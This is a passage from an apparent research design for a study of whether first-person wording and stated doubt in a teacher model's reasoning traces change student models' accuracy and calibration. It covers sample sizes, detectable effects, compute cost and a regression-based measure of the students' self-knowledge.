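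$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{2s^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The experiment can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. A reasonable guess for $s$ is 2 points, since the three keyword-removal runs of Li, Cao and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.9, though they removed different amounts and used small tests. Making several attempts per problem might reduce $\sigma$ to about 20 points.

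If researchers train two students on each of the eight sets, eight students will have learned from traces with "I" and eight from traces without it. With 3,000 test problems, the standard error is 1.06 points and the smallest detectable effect is about 3 points. The smallest detectable effect would be 3.8 points with MATH500 alone and 10.6 points with one AIME. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 21 students in each group. With 16 students in total, researchers could detect that "I" matters more when the trace also contains doubt only if its effect were at least about 6 points larger in those traces.

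A university group could train the 16 student models. Aneesh and colleagues needed about 80 GPU-hours to train the 8B Resonance model on 40,000 short traces, so the whole experiment would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or several times that with longer traces.

The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, say 3 points. The results support a replacement only if the confidence interval for the impersonal students' disadvantage excludes a loss that large. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real loss. If the true difference is zero, an experiment with 16 students and 3,000 problems has about an 80% chance of excluding a 3-point loss.

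#### Scoring self-knowledge

Counting expressions of doubt would be unfair to students whose training text had none, so each student should give a numerical chance of error after its answer, in the same format. The regression from the third section can then separate an estimate of the student's own errors (the coefficient $b$) from a sense of what the teacher finds hard. The two error rates tend to rise and fall together, which makes $b$ less certain. For $n$ problems, its standard error is about

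$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sigma_e\sqrt{n\,(1-\rho^2)}}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the scatter in the student's stated chance of error that the regression leaves unexplained, $\sigma_e$ the spread of its real error rates across problems, and $\rho$ the correlation between its error rates and the teacher's. If $\rho$ is 0.83, the correlation that Blandfort and Pawar found between one model's results and the average of others, $\sigma_d$ is 0.25 and $\sigma_e$ is 0.35, then 3,000 problems give a standard error of 0.023. Comparing one student trained with "I" and one trained without it could then reveal a difference in $b$ of about 0.09, before allowing for variation between training runs. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 would be visible, for example. The error rates themselves need many attempts per problem, since a rough estimate of the student's errors would bias $b$.

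The teacher must also fail often enough, and on different problems from the student. If R1 were almost always right on the test set, its error rate would be nearly constant across problems, and the regression could not separate the student's own weaknesses from ordinary difficulty. It would be better to choose problems after a pilot run and include many that only one of the two models can usually solve.

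Researchers should test the model's knowledge of its abilities and its self-identification separately, as described earlier, and run the same tests on the base model. If the base model already claims to be an assistant or recognises its own messages, the traces did not teach that behaviour.
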